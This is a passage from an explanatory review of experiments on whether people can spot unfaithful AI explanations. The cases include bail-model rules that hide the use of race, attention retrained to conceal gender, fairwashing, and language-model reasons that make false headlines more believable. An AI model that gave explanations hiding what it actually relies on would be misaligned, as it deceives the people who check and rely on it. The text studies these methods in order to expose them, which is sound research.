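Some of these difficulties may come from how Kim and colleagues presented the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that they hid the similarity scores and sorted the patches by class, which is not how many such classifiers work. It also objects that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. Colin and colleagues criticise Kim and colleagues for simplifying the explanations, since complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps to reach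 an answer, but Kim and colleagues showed people the earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two, because pilot participants had found the full process overwhelming.

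## Bail explanations that leave out race and gender

An unfaithful explanation can look right, unlike a heat map that marks the wall instead of the face. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built explanations of a model that predicts which defendants are too risky to release on bail. They designed the explanations to look right to law students while hiding what the students would most object to.

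In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go free until the trial. The law allows release only if the judge believes the defendant will not flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani used court records from several states on about 32,000 defendants released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each, such as age, race, housing and criminal record. They counted defendants as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime.

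### A model built to be distrusted

To find out what would make people distrust a bail model, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed the 37 features to 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students marked which features were relevant and which a model should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender, by a wide margin. The features they most often marked as relevant were previous jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

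The researchers then built a model that did the opposite of what the students wanted. It used race and gender, and it ignored jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a short list of if-then rules, so a person could read all of it:

- Defendants who are not African American are risky if they have a prior felony and an active "crime status", and not risky if they have no prior convictions.
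- African American defendants are risky if they are men who don't pay rent, or if they have no college education and don't live with a partner. They are not risky if they are at least 35 and have children, or if they earn at least $70,000.
- Everyone else is not risky.

The rules for African American defendants do not mention criminal records at all. The model nonetheless labelled 83% of unseen defendants correctly.

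Next, a program searched for other lists of rules to explain this model. It worked only from the model's outputs and favoured lists that were simple and matched them. To produce a misleading explanation, Lakkaraju and Bastani removed every condition that mentioned race or gender from the search, and scored lists higher if they included jail terms and missed court dates.

The resulting explanation sorts defendants by their current charge. It labels felony defendants risky if they have missed a court date and have at least one prior arrest. It labels misdemeanor defendants risky if they have several prior arrests and have been in jail. The model used none of these facts, yet the explanation matched its output for 98.2% of unseen defendants.

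Lakkaraju and Bastani, like many researchers, call this percentage the explanation's fidelity. "Match rate" is a less confusing name, because the percentage measures only agreement between outputs. An explanation can score highly without correctly reporting what produced those outputs.

### How a false rule can match the outputs

Suppose a model labels every member of one ethnic group risky and everyone else not risky. Most members of the group live in the north of the city, and few other people do. A false explanation claims that the model labels people risky if they live in the north. With invented figures for 1,000 defendants:

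| Defendants | Number | Model's output | False rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group, live in the north | 390 | Risky | Risky |
| In the group, live elsewhere | 10 | Risky | Not risky |
| Not in the group, live in the north | 10 | Not risky | Risky |
| Not in the group, live elsewhere | 590 | Not risky | Not risky |

The false rule matches 980 of the model's 1,000 outputs, or 98%, although the model never uses the address. If someone switched the recorded ethnicity of all 1,000 defendants, left their addresses alone and ran the model again, every output would flip. The false rule would give the same answers, so it would match only 20 outputs. An explanation that named ethnicity as the cause would have predicted the change. The 98% match rate can't reveal this difference because it is calculated only from the original records, where ethnicity and address nearly always go together.

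Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that if two features are perfectly correlated, a rule that names the wrong one can match every output. They also prove a more general result, which limits how often the best acceptable-looking explanation can disagree with the model:

disagreement ≤ a + 2b + c

Here a is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and b is how often the model disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the forbidden features. The extra disagreement from describing this alternative model in acceptable rules is c. If a and b are both 1% and c is 0.5%, there is an acceptable-looking explanation with a match rate of at least 96.5%. A model's use of race is therefore easy to hide whenever a model without race could produce nearly the same outputs.

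Even without correlated features, an explanation can get a high match rate if the model gives most defendants the same label. If a model labels 95 of every 100 defendants "not risky", the rule "nobody is risky" matches 95% of its outputs. The bail model and its misleading explanation both label a defendant "not risky" when no other rule applies. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report how many defendants the model labelled risky, so it is hard to know how much of the 98.2% match rate came from features that stand in for race and gender.

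The technique also applies outside bail decisions. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) used a program to search for rules that imitate an unfair model but look fair. On real-world data, the program found rules that closely matched the model's outputs but were considerably less unfair than the model.

### What the law students said

Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, along with a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. They then answered yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

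| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Match rate | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the acceptable two | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

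Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the last explanation as after seeing its actual rules. The groups had only about ten people each, and the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing its actual rules was one person out of 11. If one more person in that group had said yes, the ratio would have halved. But the difference is too large to attribute to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.001). The gap between 70% and 88% is less than two people, so there is little evidence that adding jail terms and missed court dates made the explanation more persuasive.

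The explanation with all four features serves as a control. It looked much like the others and had a higher match rate, but only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model, so a tidy list of rules wasn't enough to gain their trust. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. This explanation was partly false too, since the model used neither jail terms nor missed court dates, but it led most students to the same verdict as the actual rules did.

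The students who saw a misleading explanation could not have detected what was missing. They had one summary of the whole model and no defendants to try it on, and a single explanation can't show on its own whether the model works as described. The 88% therefore measures what people conclude from a list that doesn't mention race, not how well they would spot a false list if they could check it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also asked these same students what they wanted to see, so the explanation was unusually well suited to them.

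The students could still have answered that they didn't trust the model, because they had no way to tell whether it used race or gender. They knew from the earlier survey that the court data included both, and the warning implied that the model might not use the features in the explanation. But the warning was probably hard to apply, and the question encouraged trust by describing the explanation as "generated by state-of-the-art ML" and asking students to base their decision on it.

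An explanation could match nearly all of the model's outputs and still mislead. All three explanations matched at least 97% of the outputs, but the share of students who trusted the model ranged from 10% to 88%. If the students also saw the match rates, as the paper implies, they may have taken 98.2% as a guarantee that the explanation was not misleading.

The explanation misled the students about the model's use of race, which many people, and often the law, object to in itself. One could argue that this doesn't matter to defendants, because a model that really followed the acceptable rules would give 98.2% of them the same label and so send nearly the same people to jail. That similarity is a good reason to check how any bail model treats different groups, whatever features it uses.

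The other six students could explore the model with MUSE, the explanation tool Lakkaraju and Bastani had based their program on. When a user asks how the model treats defendants of different races, MUSE returns rules split by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that people can do better when they choose what to ask. This works only if the tool gives accurate answers, and a company that wanted to hide its use of race would have no reason to offer such a tool.

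### Highlighting trained to avoid gendered words

Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a false description of a model without changing it. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead retrained a model so that its highlighting would hide which inputs it used.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from short biographies whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and the researchers made gender an even better clue by keeping only one in ten of the female surgeons and of the male physicians who weren't surgeons. The classifier was right 96.4% of the time with words such as "she" and "Mr." in the text, and 93.3% of the time without them.

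The classifier gives each word a share of "attention", which determines how much that word counts when the network combines the words to choose a label. The shares add up to 100%, and researchers often highlight the words with the largest shares as an explanation. In the original classifier, gendered words received 50.3% of the attention. Pruthi and colleagues then added a penalty during training:

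penalty = −λ × log(1 − attention to gendered words)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention goes to gendered words and 0.01 when 1% does. Even with λ = 0.1, these words' share of the attention fell to 0.08%, and the classifier was still right 96.4% of the time.

The classifier must still have been using gender, since it could not reach that accuracy without gendered words. This was possible because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it assigns attention. In "Ms. X practices medicine", the network's representation of "practices" can include the information that the person is a woman. In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to identify a person's gender, then set its attention to gendered words to exactly zero. The network still got more than 99% of the answers right.

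Three graduate students who knew nothing about the research then judged 50 biographies with each of three kinds of highlighting. The third kind came from an earlier method that trains attention to differ as much as possible from the original, and it mostly marked a single uninformative word. All three classifiers were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

| Highlighting | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Does it capture what drove the predictions? (1 to 4) |
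|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to avoid gendered words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Trained to differ from the original | 0% | 1.00 |

This is a very small version of the test Papenmeier and colleagues had called for, which uses plausible but unfaithful highlighting. The difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. All three students gave the senseless-looking highlighting the lowest possible rating, but they rated the deceptive highlighting, which still marked relevant words like "medicine", almost as highly as the original.

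The 0% is less striking than it looks because students who didn't answer "yes" had to choose "No, I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction". That was a reasonable answer when no gendered word was highlighted, and it doesn't mean they were confident the classifier ignored gender. The wording may also explain why they never answered "yes" when the highlighting was senseless, even though they thought it told them nothing about the predictions. The 66% can't be scored as right or wrong, because Pruthi and colleagues did not test whether changing "Ms." to "Mr." in each biography would have changed its label.

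Other kinds of highlighting can be manipulated in the same way. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) examines methods that highlight words according to how sensitive the output is to each one. It describes how to hide gender bias by shifting most of the highlighting from gendered pronouns to words such as "the" and "of".

### Acceptable features that the model really uses

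Neither experiment measured whether people followed the advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where 600 online participants judged whether 14 biographies belonged to professors or teachers. One classifier could use only job-related words such as "faculty" and "phd". Another could use only words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies that both classifiers labelled the same way, so all participants received the same advice. Some saw highlighting from one of the classifiers, and others saw none.

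Six of the 14 labels were wrong, and all six followed stereotypes: female professors were labelled as teachers and male teachers as professors. People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the classifier as less fair and overruled it more often, but they overruled correct labels as well as wrong ones. People who saw job-related words highlighted tended to accept the stereotyped mistakes. Neither group was more accurate than the group without highlighting. So a developer could make users more willing to accept the same six mistakes just by changing which words the explanation highlights.

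The highlighting in that experiment was faithful. A faithful explanation can also hide a bias if readers don't know what a feature stands for. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where 350 online participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. They had advice from a model that approved 60% of the men they saw and 40% of the women. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

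The chart lowered fairness ratings of the model that used gender but had no significant effect on ratings of the model that used colleges. Some participants instead began to judge colleges as that model did. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". With either model, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who did not, even when they had noticed the bias.

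Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of those with the college version which colleges were associated with women. People who learned both facts rated the model as less fair, and those who also had the chart approved more women than before. Their decisions were still not significantly fairer than those of people who had been given neither the chart nor these facts. The bail explanation mentions home ownership several times, so a law student who knew that home ownership correlates with race would have had similar grounds to question it. The student would still not have known that the model was using race itself.

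## Data scientists and clinicians who might be expected to notice

Apart from the law students, most participants so far had no special knowledge of the systems or subjects they were judging. A data scientist knows how models go wrong, and a hospital doctor knows which parts of a chest X-ray matter, so either might recognise a bad explanation that an online worker would accept.

### A spike at age 38

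For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists which problems came up in their work and built those problems into a test. The test used 1994 US census data and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model, and answered questions that directed them to each problem.

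The eleven participants each worked with one of two widely used tools. Six had a generalized additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, so a chart of one feature's scores shows exactly how the model uses that feature. The other five had SHAP, a program that divides the credit for a model's output among its features.

Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, which can cause errors. To imitate this, Kaur and colleagues changed the age of 10% of the high earners in their data to 38, the average. Because they changed only high earners, being 38 became a sign of a high income. Suppose that 100 people in the data are really 38 and 30 of them are high earners. If another 100 high earners are recorded as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 30% to 65%.

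The age chart therefore had a spike at 38. Four of the 11 data scientists found it suspicious. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." One was satisfied after running a separate test on the data that agreed with SHAP, but the test was bound to agree because the chart accurately reflected faulty data.

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
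| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The first four problems were hidden in the data. Participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 cases, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or doubt as noticing. The last two are general cautions that a data scientist could raise without studying the charts closely. Participants were still confident that they understood the charts (5.6 out of 7 on average) and that the explanations were reasonable (5.0).

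This part of the study had no group without tools, so it can't show whether the tools made people less careful. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later included that comparison in an experiment where 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Those with interpretability tools were 17% less accurate than those without, and spent about a fifth as much time on the task. The tools evidently led people to stop looking too soon.

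### Charts with the names rearranged

The charts in the interviews were genuine. For a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues also made false charts by rearranging the feature names so that the model's least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. About half the participants saw the false charts, and the rest saw the originals.

People with rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the *explanations* were reasonable. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, which few people in any group did. The survey could have missed a modest increase in suspicion. If 10% of people with genuine charts had voiced a suspicion, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to roughly 25% among people with rearranged charts.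 If most people with rearranged charts had voiced suspicions, the survey would almost certainly have detected the difference.

One would expect these answers from people who believed the charts. A reader who trusts a chart showing that a model bases its predictions on trivial features can sensibly conclude that the model is poor and that the explanation was useful for revealing this. The participants noticed that something was wrong but blamed the model, which was the same one the other group had seen with genuine charts. Some of the people who guessed ages from photographs made a similar mistake when they concluded from random maps that the network relied on the wrong parts of the photographs.

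Their doubts also had little effect on their recommendations. People shown rearranged charts rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, leaving about two-thirds in favour.

When asked for their reasons, many cited experience and intuition. One said the performance figures looked good and that he or she would deploy the model and see whether it worked. Others found the charts reassuring, or made up a story to fit them. One participant, shown rearranged charts, decided that it "makes actual sense" for a white, college-educated person with a full-time job and a civilian spouse to have a high income. Another, shown genuine charts, thought widowed people earned more because they were likely to inherit. In the interviews, participants had also trusted the tools partly because they were popular.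 One data scientist said of SHAP that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Most participants also did not know what the charts measured. When asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% described it accurately for the charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% for each of the other two types. Around half didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Someone who doesn't know what "important" means can still read the third most important feature off such a chart, but would have trouble judging whether the ranking was believable.

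The additive model's charts seem to have been easier to judge. People who used them answered factual questions about them more accurately than SHAP users did, and lost more confidence in the model when the names were rearranged. Readers may be more likely to object to a false explanation when they understand it.

### Experience and AI training

Kaur and colleagues found that participants who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings and were less confident in the explanations (r = −0.17) and the model (r = −0.27). Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong, but experience accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence.

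This scepticism also doesn't show that experience helps people tell false explanations from genuine ones, because the analysis pooled people who had seen genuine charts with people who had seen rearranged ones. Experienced data scientists may just distrust every chart a little more. Individual answers were mixed. Someone with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while someone with four years' experience saw rearranged charts and found no red flags.

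Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without AI training directly. The trained group were 96 undergraduates who were taking an AI course and had passed a knowledge test. The others were 83 online workers of similar age and education who knew nothing about AI or programming. All of them watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made identical moves, chosen by the same algorithm, and differed only in what they displayed:

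- One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language.
- Another merely announced them, as in "I will move right."
- The third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was, and it always chose the move with the highest one.

The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many thought the numbers reflected an underlying method and could help them fix faults, although few worked out what the numbers meant. The online workers ranked the two robots about equally for intelligence but preferred the one that announced its moves on every other measure. One worker considered the numbers intelligent because they were incomprehensible.

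Ehsan and colleagues call this an unwarranted faith in numbers, which seems fair for unlabelled numbers. But the numbers were also the only faithful explanation shown. The everyday-language reasons came from a separate translation program that produced what a person might say when making the same move. Both groups generally liked those reasons best, so training did not lead the students to prefer the faithful explanation over the plausible one. The experiment didn't test whether they could have recognised the difference if asked to look for it. It also compared students with online workers, so the results may not apply to professional AI developers.

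### Heat maps of the wrong part of the chest

Clinicians usually know less than data scientists about how a model works, but much more about the cases. In a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether this knowledge of cases helps clinicians recognise a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

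Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe well enough, and looked at their chest X-rays and test results. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient safety website, says that the advice for three of the patients came from systematically biased models.

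The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians (226) also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray the model used. For a biased model, the heat map might mark the patient's low bone density, a sign of old age, not pneumonia. Unlike the bail explanations, these maps showed the model's fault.

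Without AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports how much this changed, in percentage points:

| Advice | Without a heat map | With a heat map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| From a biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.2 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with biased advice, so a drop of 11.3 points means about one more mistake per clinician. Most of these mistakes were diagnoses of conditions the patient did not have.

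If clinicians had used the heat maps to identify biased advice, the maps should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard ones. The improvement was 2.2 points with the biased models and 1.5 with the standard ones, a negligible difference. The 2.2-point improvement could also be due to chance. Even if all the judgements were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 5 points, and the true interval must be wider because each clinician made several judgements. The maps may therefore have helped somewhat, but even a 5-point benefit would leave more than half of the harm caused by the biased models.

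The experiment found a 9.1-point drop with explanations and a larger drop without them, so it doesn't show that explanations made matters worse. The advice did the harm, and the heat maps failed to prevent it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) mentions only the drop with explanations in arguing that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors. Physicians can also be misled without any explanation. In another experiment, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and also judged the drug to be more effective for them.

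Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice the heat maps and disregard the advice, because the marked areas clearly had nothing to do with the illness. The published figures measure only diagnostic accuracy, so they don't show whether anyone found the maps strange. To benefit from a map, a clinician had to see that it marked bone instead of lung, believe that the map was accurate, conclude that the model was using age, and set the advice aside. The advice could still mislead a clinician who took all but the last step. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

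The setting may also have affected the results, because the clinicians were filling in an online survey and no real patients were at risk. They were younger than average for their profession, and radiologists, who read X-rays for a living, might have understood the maps better.

### Whether to believe an odd explanation

The data scientists who saw rearranged charts were wrong to believe them, because the charts misrepresented a model that was not at fault. Clinicians who believed the heat maps, however, would have had good reason to ignore the biased advice and could have kept their accuracy near 73%. Simply telling professionals to be more sceptical of explanations might therefore help data scientists but lead clinicians to dismiss a real warning as a faulty heat map.

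Neither group could have told from professional knowledge alone whether an explanation was faithful. A doctor knows that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, but is no better placed than the participants who guessed ages to tell whether an odd map is faithful. Doctors can rarely check by changing the input and rerunning the model. Data scientists normally can, but the survey gave them only fixed charts.

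### Newer experiments with clinicians

Recent results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians who received explanations with the AI's recommendations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The results may differ because systematically biased models are harder to catch, or because the explanations in that study were more useful than heat maps.

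Evidence that heat maps improve accuracy remains weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a saliency heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. As with the age estimates, replacing a genuine map with a false one could remove little accuracy, because the genuine map added so little.

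There is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong *advice*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice and several kinds of explanation, some written by a language model. With these explanations, lay people became more likely to follow the system uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. However, a physician who recognises the condition can reject a wrong diagnosis without reading the explanation, and might accept a false explanation of a correct diagnosis because the advice would give them no reason to check it.

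Physicians' resistance also seems to depend on how well supported the advice looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then saw a language model's answers. The researchers recorded how often physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer, and how often those who had been right held out against an incorrect one:

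| The model's answer | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice | Adopted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% | 65% |

The citations were associated with a 43-point rise in the adoption of correct advice and a 57-point rise for incorrect advice. The gap between the two adoption rates, a measure of how well physicians told good advice from bad, shrank from 26 points to 12. Other physicians had rated whether the citations supported the answers, so the two sets of answers may have differed in more than their citations. Still, medical training did not stop these physicians from accepting wrong answers that appeared to be supported by evidence.

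Medical knowledge can also go into the explanations themselves. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, developed explanations for a model that recommends insulin doses. Standard methods sometimes gave reasons that made no medical sense, so a panel of three experts reviewed the explanations, and engineers turned their objections into rules. In simplified form, the program that writes the explanations then minimises

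mismatch with the model's outputs + λ × violations of the medical rules

A larger λ lets the explanation depart further from the model's behaviour to satisfy the rules. He and colleagues repeated the process until the panel agreed that the explanations fitted medical common sense.

Some of the odd reasons may have been errors of the explanation method, and removing those would make the explanations more faithful. But if the model did base a dose on something irrelevant, the rules would tend to keep that out of the explanation too. The experts' ratings don't show which of these happened, because an item counted as correct if the experts thought it should affect the dose, whether or not it had affected the model's recommendation.

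In a trial of the finished system, junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with its help. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups reported more confidence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises 2023 research with a similar pattern, in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly benefit experts. Senior clinicians are the most likely to recognise a medically absurd reason, but they have little chance to do so when a system is designed to give only sensible-looking reasons.

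## False reasons and false references in written explanations

A written explanation should be easier to judge than a heat map because its claim is in words, whereas a doctor has to work out what a heat map means before objecting to it. If an AI system calls a headline true because a charity announced an event, anyone who knows that the charity announced nothing can reject the explanation. But people often ask AI systems about things they don't know, and then a false reason may give them more grounds to believe a false answer.

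### Reasons for believing false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, ran an experiment with 589 US adults and 28 news headlines. Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw a verdict from an AI system, which was correct about half the time, and could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict ("This is true" or "This is false"), and the others also read a reason for it.

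The researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a headline and the opening "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence with a reason. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the honest version, participants read that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. In the deceptive version, they read that the headline was true and that Planned Parenthood was launching a nationwide bus tour.

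People changed their ratings more after deceptive reasons than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, and suggest that they may share the novelty and emotional pull of fake news. A simpler explanation is that deceptive feedback left people more room to change their ratings. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4. An honest verdict can raise the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. If the person moves halfway towards the AI's verdict each time, the rating changes by 0.5 points after the honest verdict and 1.5 after the deceptive one, although the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. This difference in room would produce the same pattern as the study found if people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth.

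Comparing deceptive verdicts with and without reasons is a better test of whether the reasons mattered:

| Reported effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The figures for true headlines may be too large. Danry and colleagues fitted a regression with extra terms for combinations, such as a true headline with a deceptive verdict. In such a model, −1.72 would normally be the difference between a deceptive verdict's effects on true and false headlines, so the drop for true headlines would be 1.01 points (0.71 − 1.72), and reasons would add another 0.40 to the drop. On either reading, most of the effect came from the bare verdict, and adding reasons made it roughly 40% to 45% larger.

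As in the hotel-review experiment, the analysis treated all 11,780 ratings as independent, so the correct p-values are probably larger than the published ones. This difference matters little for true headlines, where the published p-value for the effect of reasons is 0.0001, but more for false headlines, where it is 0.009.

### Trivia, and a black box that is orange

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports results for 610 people who judged trivia statements instead of headlines. A deceptive verdict without a reason raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, more than it did for false headlines. Adding a reason made no significant difference to belief in false statements (0.01 points, p = 0.94) or true ones (−0.28 points, p = 0.19).

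Danry and colleagues suggest that people care little about trivia and so will accept the AI's verdict without a reason. Participants also reported knowing less about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 out of 5). People who have no idea whether a statement is true may believe the AI without a reason, so giving one would have little further effect.

One of the published trivia examples seems to have its facts reversed. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and gives an "honest" explanation about matte black paint. Flight recorders are bright orange so that they stand out in wreckage, which is what participants would have read in the "deceptive" explanation. If the experiment used the same labels, it counted people who learned the right answer from the AI as deceived. One statement would hardly change the averages, but the apparent error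 suggests how hard false explanations are to spot. The researchers had checked each explanation after instruction from a professional fact-checker, while participants had only a few moments with each one.

### Reasons that do not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues call some of the deceptive reasons logically invalid, meaning that they would not have supported the verdict even if they were true. The bus tour is an example, because an organisation can tour the country without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". Another is the reason given for a headline claiming that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, which was a quotation about voting for Hillary Clinton. Readers can notice this kind of mismatch without knowing anything about the events, just as they might notice that a swapped explanation doesn't fit the case.

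Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive reason was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). If about half of the reasons were invalid, valid reasons would have added around 0.5 points to the effect of the bare verdict, and invalid ones around 0.15. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

Danry and colleagues think their result for false headlines suggests that teaching people logic could protect them. It might, but each headline came with only one deceptive reason, so comparing valid with invalid reasons also meant comparing different headlines. The divorce story had an invalid reason, while a story that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it had a reason they classed as valid. People may have doubted the divorce because it sounded absurd, whatever reason they read. Giving some participants a valid reason and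 others an invalid reason for the same headline would show whether the reason's validity made a difference.

In a later analysis, the researchers asked another language model, GPT-4, to estimate how the public would see each reason. Reasons were more effective when GPT-4 estimated that people would see them as supporting the verdict. Its estimates of how likely people were to believe the facts in a reason made no significant difference. This fits the idea that readers pay more attention to whether a reason is coherent than to whether it is true, although the analysis relies on a language model's guesses about readers.

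A reason can also be logically valid but false. For a true headline about plans by Newsmax, a conservative news company, to expand, the deceptive reason was that Newsmax had no such plans and was restructuring to cut its debt. If true, this reason would refute the headline. A careful reader who knew nothing about Newsmax would find no fault with the reason.

### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Each participant in the experiment answered three questions that test reflective thinking, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People with higher scores were not significantly better at resisting deceptive verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. But three questions give a noisy measure, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

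People who reported more trust in the AI were more easily swayed by deceptive verdicts given without reasons. Adding reasons did not significantly widen the gap between trusting and distrustful people. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, so some may have reported more trust because they had already believed the AI.

Surprisingly, among people who read deceptive reasons, those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence. Alternatively, the reasons may have made people feel knowledgeable, since participants appear to have rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback. Most people who read empty explanations in the diet app likewise felt they had understood the app.

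This was also one of many exploratory tests, so a p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence. More importantly, the experiment didn't measure what participants actually knew. Someone who had read Planned Parenthood's announcements that spring could have recognised the false headline, and the experiment provides no evidence against this. It does suggest that feeling informed gives people little protection against being misled.

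### Links that people do not open

Reference links should help people who lack knowledge, because they can open the source and check. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied how such links affect trust when some are bad. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI search answers to nine queries, on topics such as gun control, adult vaccines and inflation. One group of 814 people saw only the text, and another 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias.

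References raised this average by 0.09 points (p = 0.03), which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among people who had not worked in technology.

For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also made a version with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Everyone in the reference group saw the bad version of three answers, chosen at random. Their trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.41). Li and Aral conclude that references build trust even when they are invalid.

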